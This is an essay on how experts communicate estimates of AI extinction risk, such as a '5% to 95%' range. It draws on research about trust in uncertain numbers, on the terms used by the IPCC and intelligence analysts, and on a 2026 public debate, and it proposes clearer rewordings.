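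Harford notes that forecasters can build a reputation even when their forecasts aren't accurate. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising his successes. That is harder with extinction, because nobody would be left to claim credit for predicting it. Nobody would be left to blame a person who had said 0.1% either, whereas a person who says 95% may be ridiculed for years if nothing happens, although they can reply that their warnings helped. Forecasters who fear ridicule therefore have a reason to give low numbers, while those who want attention have a reason to give high ones, and we can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

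Gold would prefer people to describe the dangers without giving a probability. That would avoid suggesting a precision nobody has, but it wouldn't make the warnings easier to check. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". That claim contains no number and is at least as hard to test as Hubinger's estimate.

Tetlock dealt with vague expert forecasts by making the experts define the event and set a deadline, then waiting to see whether it happened. A speaker who says "5% to 95%" can at least set a date by which to check for the findings that would move either end of the range.

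## What listeners take from a wide range

Psychologists have tested how people respond when experts admit uncertainty. Most of their experiments used ranges for quantities, such as the number of people out of work. Fewer used ranges for probabilities, and those ranges were narrower than 5% to 95%.

### Trust in numbers that come with a range

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, on whether experts lose the public's trust when they admit uncertainty. In the first, participants read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale,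 was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal warning.

Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and barely changed trust in the people who produced it. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. The researchers also tested 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Those who read that unemployment was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw no range did, but trusted it just as much. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that a vague warning lowered trust in the information more than a range did.

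All these ranges were for quantities, and nearly all came with a central estimate, which "5% to 95%" lacks. In one version of the third experiment, though, readers learned only that unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000. They trusted the number about half a point less than readers who saw the single figure of 116,000 did. Readers who saw both the figure and the range trusted the number about as much as those who saw the figure alone.

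Doubling the width of a range for unemployment made no clear difference to trust, perhaps because few readers know how wide such a range should be. They would find the width of a probability range easier to judge, since they know that probabilities run from 0% to 100%.

### Advice that listeners follow

In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*) found that people rated advisers who said they were "not sure" worse than confident ones, but did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they rated probabilities such as 73% or 85% more favourably than ones near 50%, which could count against an adviser whose honest estimate is about 50%, as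 Irving's is.

In the later *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), 17,615 people predicted sports results, Covid-19 deaths or other people's preferences. They then saw an adviser's estimate and could adopt it or move their own towards it. For a football game, the adviser might predict a total of 45 points, and some participants also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw such an interval followed the advice more often or more closely, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Again, the intervals were for quantities and had a best guess in the middle.

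Listeners also want an answer to be informative. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and report three studies in which participants ranked estimates of quantities. A forecast that tomorrow's high will be between −20 and 50 degrees is almost certain to be right, but it is useless for deciding what to wear. "5% to 95%" lacks even the advantage of probably containing the answer, because the outcome will be either extinction or survival, and neither is a value in that range.

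### Ranges for probabilities

Ranges for probabilities are closer to the case of AI. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 243 people that a geologist had estimated the chance of a flood or forest fire spreading a certain distance. The geologist called it "unlikely", "20%" or "10–30%". Participants then learned that it had spread that far. The geologist lost credibility in every case, but lost the most after saying "unlikely". The loss did not differ significantly between the single figure and the range.

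In another experiment with 246 people, Jenkins and her co-authors compared "20%" with "10–30%" and "15–25%". They found no significant differences in the geologist's credibility, in how worried people were, or in how likely they thought the event was. A range 20 percentage points wide therefore seems to neither help nor harm a speaker much. But all three answers centre on 20%, so a listener who ignored the width would lose very little, whereas one who ignored the width of "5% to 95%" would miss nearly everything the speaker said.

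Evidence is mixed on whether giving a range protects the speaker if things go badly. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies in which participants saw mock forecasts with either a single probability or a range. When participants judged a forecast in hindsight, they tended to blame the source less and find it more credible if it had given a range. Jenkins and colleagues found no such advantage.

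### The middle or the worst end

A listener who has to act on a range may reduce it to one number. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, studied which number people choose. They asked 646 people at a shopping mall in North Carolina to imagine moving to one of two areas with different disease risks. In one version, two studies disagreed about the risk of a nerve disease in Area A. The researchers adjusted the known risk in Area B until each participant thought the two areas were equally bad.

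| Estimates for Area A, in cases per million | People | Median answer | Mean answer | Chose 240 | Chose 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 58 | 180 | 191 | 13 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 | 29 | 175 | 170 | 1 | 4 |
| 110, then 240 from a later study | 94 | 185 | 197 | 23 | 0 |
| 240, then 110 from a later study | 74 | 175 | 159 | 0 | 18 |

The midpoint of the two estimates was always 175, and the typical participant answered close to it. But when the higher estimate came last, more than a fifth of participants treated it as the true risk. When the estimates were closer together, at 150 and 200, only 3 of 65 did. The order mattered even when the researchers didn't say which study was more recent.

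These risks were around 1 in 6,000 and came from two studies that disagreed, so the results may not carry over to one person's range for extinction. If they do, the typical listener would take "5% to 95%" to mean about 50%, roughly one in five would take it to mean 95%, and the average would be about 61%. Saying "95% to 5%" instead might lower the average to about 47%.

Other evidence on whether people focus on the worst end of a range is inconsistent. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* reviews work by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which people saw the upper limit of a range as the most reliable estimate. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which most people worried more about a colon cancer risk of "somewhere between 5% and 13%" than about one of 9%. In follow-up studies,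 a range increased worry when it appeared in text but reduced it when shown on a bar graph. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* lists several studies in which perceived risk did not differ significantly between people given a range and people given a single probability.

People also disagree about how likely the values between the two ends are. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that some people imagine a bell curve, with the middle values most likely, while others imagine different shapes. The pattern was similar for probabilities and quantities. People were more likely to imagine a bell curve if they were better with numbers or were also shown a best estimate. A bell curve would misrepresent the view of person A, who thinks the risk is either 5% or 95%, and nothing in between.

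Motives also affect how people interpret a range. In two studies, *Seeing what you want to see* found that people's worldviews influenced which values in a range they thought most likely, and that the effect was weaker when the correct interpretation was clear. So someone who already fears AI may hear "5% to 95%" as a warning, while someone who thinks the fear is overblown may hear an admission that the danger could be small, and both interpretations are consistent with the stated range.

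### Vague sources and conflicting sources

Two experts who both say "5% to 95%" give listeners much the same limits as one who says 5% and another who says 95%, but listeners treat the two cases differently. Three studies in *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed over two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, and thought the conflicting sources less credible. Preferences split almost evenly when the possible outcome was bad, so the finding is a weak guide to how people respond to estimates of extinction risk.

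A later experiment with money at stake used probabilities. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* compared conflicting estimates, where one source gave a 25% chance of success and another gave 75%, with a vague range of 25% to 75%. Participants treated the conflicting estimates and the range the same way when choosing between either one and a smaller certain reward, but overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting estimates when choosing directly between the two.

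A speaker who presents a dispute among experts as a range may therefore make the subject sound more settled than it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, the concerned experts and the sceptics mostly had definite views, and each group had reasons for its figure. "Some say 0.12% and some say 20%" is less comfortable to hear than a range, but it naturally leads listeners to ask why the experts disagree.

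### Words in place of numbers

Some critics of p(doom) want experts to warn people without giving a number. The best evidence on words for probabilities comes from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. These reports use terms with fixed meanings, such as "unlikely" (below 33%) and "very likely" (above 90%).

Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these terms in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability that each conveyed, with a lower and an upper limit. In every sample, they thought the probabilities were closer to 50% than the panel had intended.

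Readers who saw the numbers beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", came significantly closer to the intended meaning than readers who could look up the terms in the IPCC's table. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) recommends printing the numbers every time and redefining the terms based on how people ordinarily use them. In British and Australian samples, about 40% of readers' estimates fitted such definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own.

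The ranges in these experiments on probabilities explain what a word means rather than express uncertainty about a probability. The experiments are relevant to AI because "a serious risk" has no fixed meaning, so listeners would have even more freedom to supply their own.

### The public debate of September 2026

In September 2026, p(doom) reached an audience that had mostly never heard of it. Coxon's resignation post, which accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios. Hubinger publicly supported the warning and gave a figure of over 10%, which spread it much further. Many people took his post as either a communications blunder or an attempt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful just before the company sold shares to the public.

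Axios reported that people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the labs compared it with risks they know. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and an aircraft maker that announced such a risk would have to ground its fleet. Most listeners can't tell when a speaker uses 10% to mean "I have very little idea, but I can't call it negligible".

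The figure also changed as people repeated it. Hubinger had written that the risk was over 10% within the next decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an essay devoted to examining that number, restates it both as "a one in ten chance", which turns a lower limit into an estimate, and as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which is about six years too early. People repeating a range can also drop either end, and "up to 95%" makes a better headline than "as little as 5%".

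Gold objects that non-technical people, including journalists, will take a percentage from the head of a safety team as an expert's measurement. He contrasts AI researchers with epidemiologists, who could study infected populations and compare earlier outbreaks during the Covid-19 pandemic. He accepts that probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but he thinks it irresponsible to publish one without supporting data. He also mentions that Hubinger finished college only in 2019, but this point is weaker because Hinton, who has worked on AI for decades, gives a similar figure.

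Amanda Shendruk, who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks listeners are trusting the speaker's reputation, since there is no method for them to check, and that averaging experts' estimates only combines many baseless numbers into one. She also thinks the debate distracts from harms AI is already causing, and cites a public database of more than 1,600 incidents.

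Harford asks what exchanging these numbers is meant to achieve. Some forecasts are small talk and some are bids for attention, while others help people make decisions. Even an accurate forecast can fail to help. He describes strategists at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could have an excellent estimate of p(doom) and still not know which kind of disaster to prepare for.

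### Replies from people who give numbers

The main reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have a judgment about the risk, and their listeners find it harder to see. Gold himself writes that AI poses serious risks and that it is reasonable to warn people about them. A senator deciding whether to support a ban on superintelligence still needs to know whether "serious" means something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000.

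Foreign policy analysts have had the same argument. Friedman and colleagues describe critics who thought that explicit probabilities would give subjective judgments an illusion of rigour. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding makes forecasts less accurate, which is a reply to those critics, but only for questions whose outcomes forecasters eventually learn.

The trust experiments are another argument for giving numbers. *Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, takes the work of van der Bles and her co-authors to show that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty. Readers became less confident in the number, as they should, without losing trust in its source. But those readers were judging official statistics compiled from data. The experiments don't show that people would still trust the source if they learned that the number was a personal judgment,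 which is what Gold and Shendruk want them to learn.

Researchers also have reason to be candid about the risk. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". If a researcher privately puts the risk at 10% but tells the public only that AI has risks like any other technology, the public is worse informed than the researcher's colleagues. Employees of AI companies have a particular duty to be candid, because their companies are helping to create the risk.

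Both sides could accept a number whose basis is clear. A speaker can answer much of Gold's objection by saying, "I think it's above 10%, but that is my own judgment, and no data exist that could confirm it." Widening the number to "5% to 95%" doesn't answer the objection, and the range may sound even more like the result of a calculation because it resembles a pair of percentiles.

### Likelihood and confidence

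Climate scientists and intelligence analysts try to solve this problem by reporting likelihood, which is how probable the event is, separately from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgment is. The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, according to the evidence and how far experts agree. Under its guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, which would include extinction, and should explain why they are presenting them.

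The US standard for intelligence analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has seven terms for likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). A range of 5% to 95% covers the five terms in between, so an analyst who gave it would rule out only "almost no chance" and "almost certain". The directive also tells analysts not to put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, a reader might take "low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely.

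A confidence level is also ambiguous. "Low confidence" may mean that there is little evidence, that experts disagree, or that the analyst expects the estimate to change. The phrase is also a verbal warning, and verbal warnings lowered trust most in the experiments on official statistics, so it helps to give the reason for the low confidence.

### Rewriting "5% to 95%"

The original range doesn't give enough information to work out a better version, so each rewritten statement below suits a different speaker. All of them are about AI causing human extinction by 2100.

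| Form | Rewritten statement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Climate assessment | "It is about as likely as not (33–66%). Confidence is low, because evidence is limited and experts disagree." | A central region, and the reasons for doubt |
| US intelligence | "There is a roughly even chance (45–55%). We have low confidence in this judgment, because no past event is closely comparable." | A narrower central region, with the basis for it in a separate sentence |
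| Number and what would change it | "About 50%. I'd go to 5% if I learned that alignment was easy, and to 95% if I learned that it was hard." | A single estimate, and the research that could move it |
| Range for an unknown chance | "The chance depends on how hard alignment is. I'm 90% sure that it is between 5% and 95%, and my average is 40%." | What the two ends mean, and an overall probability |
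| Range with no best guess | "I can rule out anything below 5% or above 95%, but I have no basis for choosing a figure in between." | A clear statement that no central estimate exists |
| Range of other people's views | "People I take seriously say anything from 5% to 95%. I say 20%." | The speaker's own estimate |
| Range across policies | "If governments halt development until it is safe, 5%. If companies race, 95%." | How much depends on what people do |
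| Refusal | "I don't know, and any number I gave would be a guess." | An honest label |

The first three statements all centre on 50% but mean different things. Person B, who puts the risk at 50% however hard alignment is, could agree that there is a roughly even chance but couldn't make the third statement. The third statement follows Lewis's advice to state how far an estimate might move, and it is the only one of the three that could help a listener work out which experiments are worth funding.

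The experiments on trust and advice support giving a central estimate along with any range. A speaker who has no central estimate shouldn't invent one to sound more credible, but can still give more information than the range alone, for example by answering Lohn's two questions about how strong the evidence is for extinction and how strong it is against.

Longer statements are easier to misquote. Someone could shorten the policy version to "95%" as easily as Shendruk shortened "over 10%" to "one in ten", which is one reason to put each condition before its number. Still, the policy version comes closest to starting the kind of conversation Harford wants, because a listener is likely to ask next what a halt would involve and who could enforce it.
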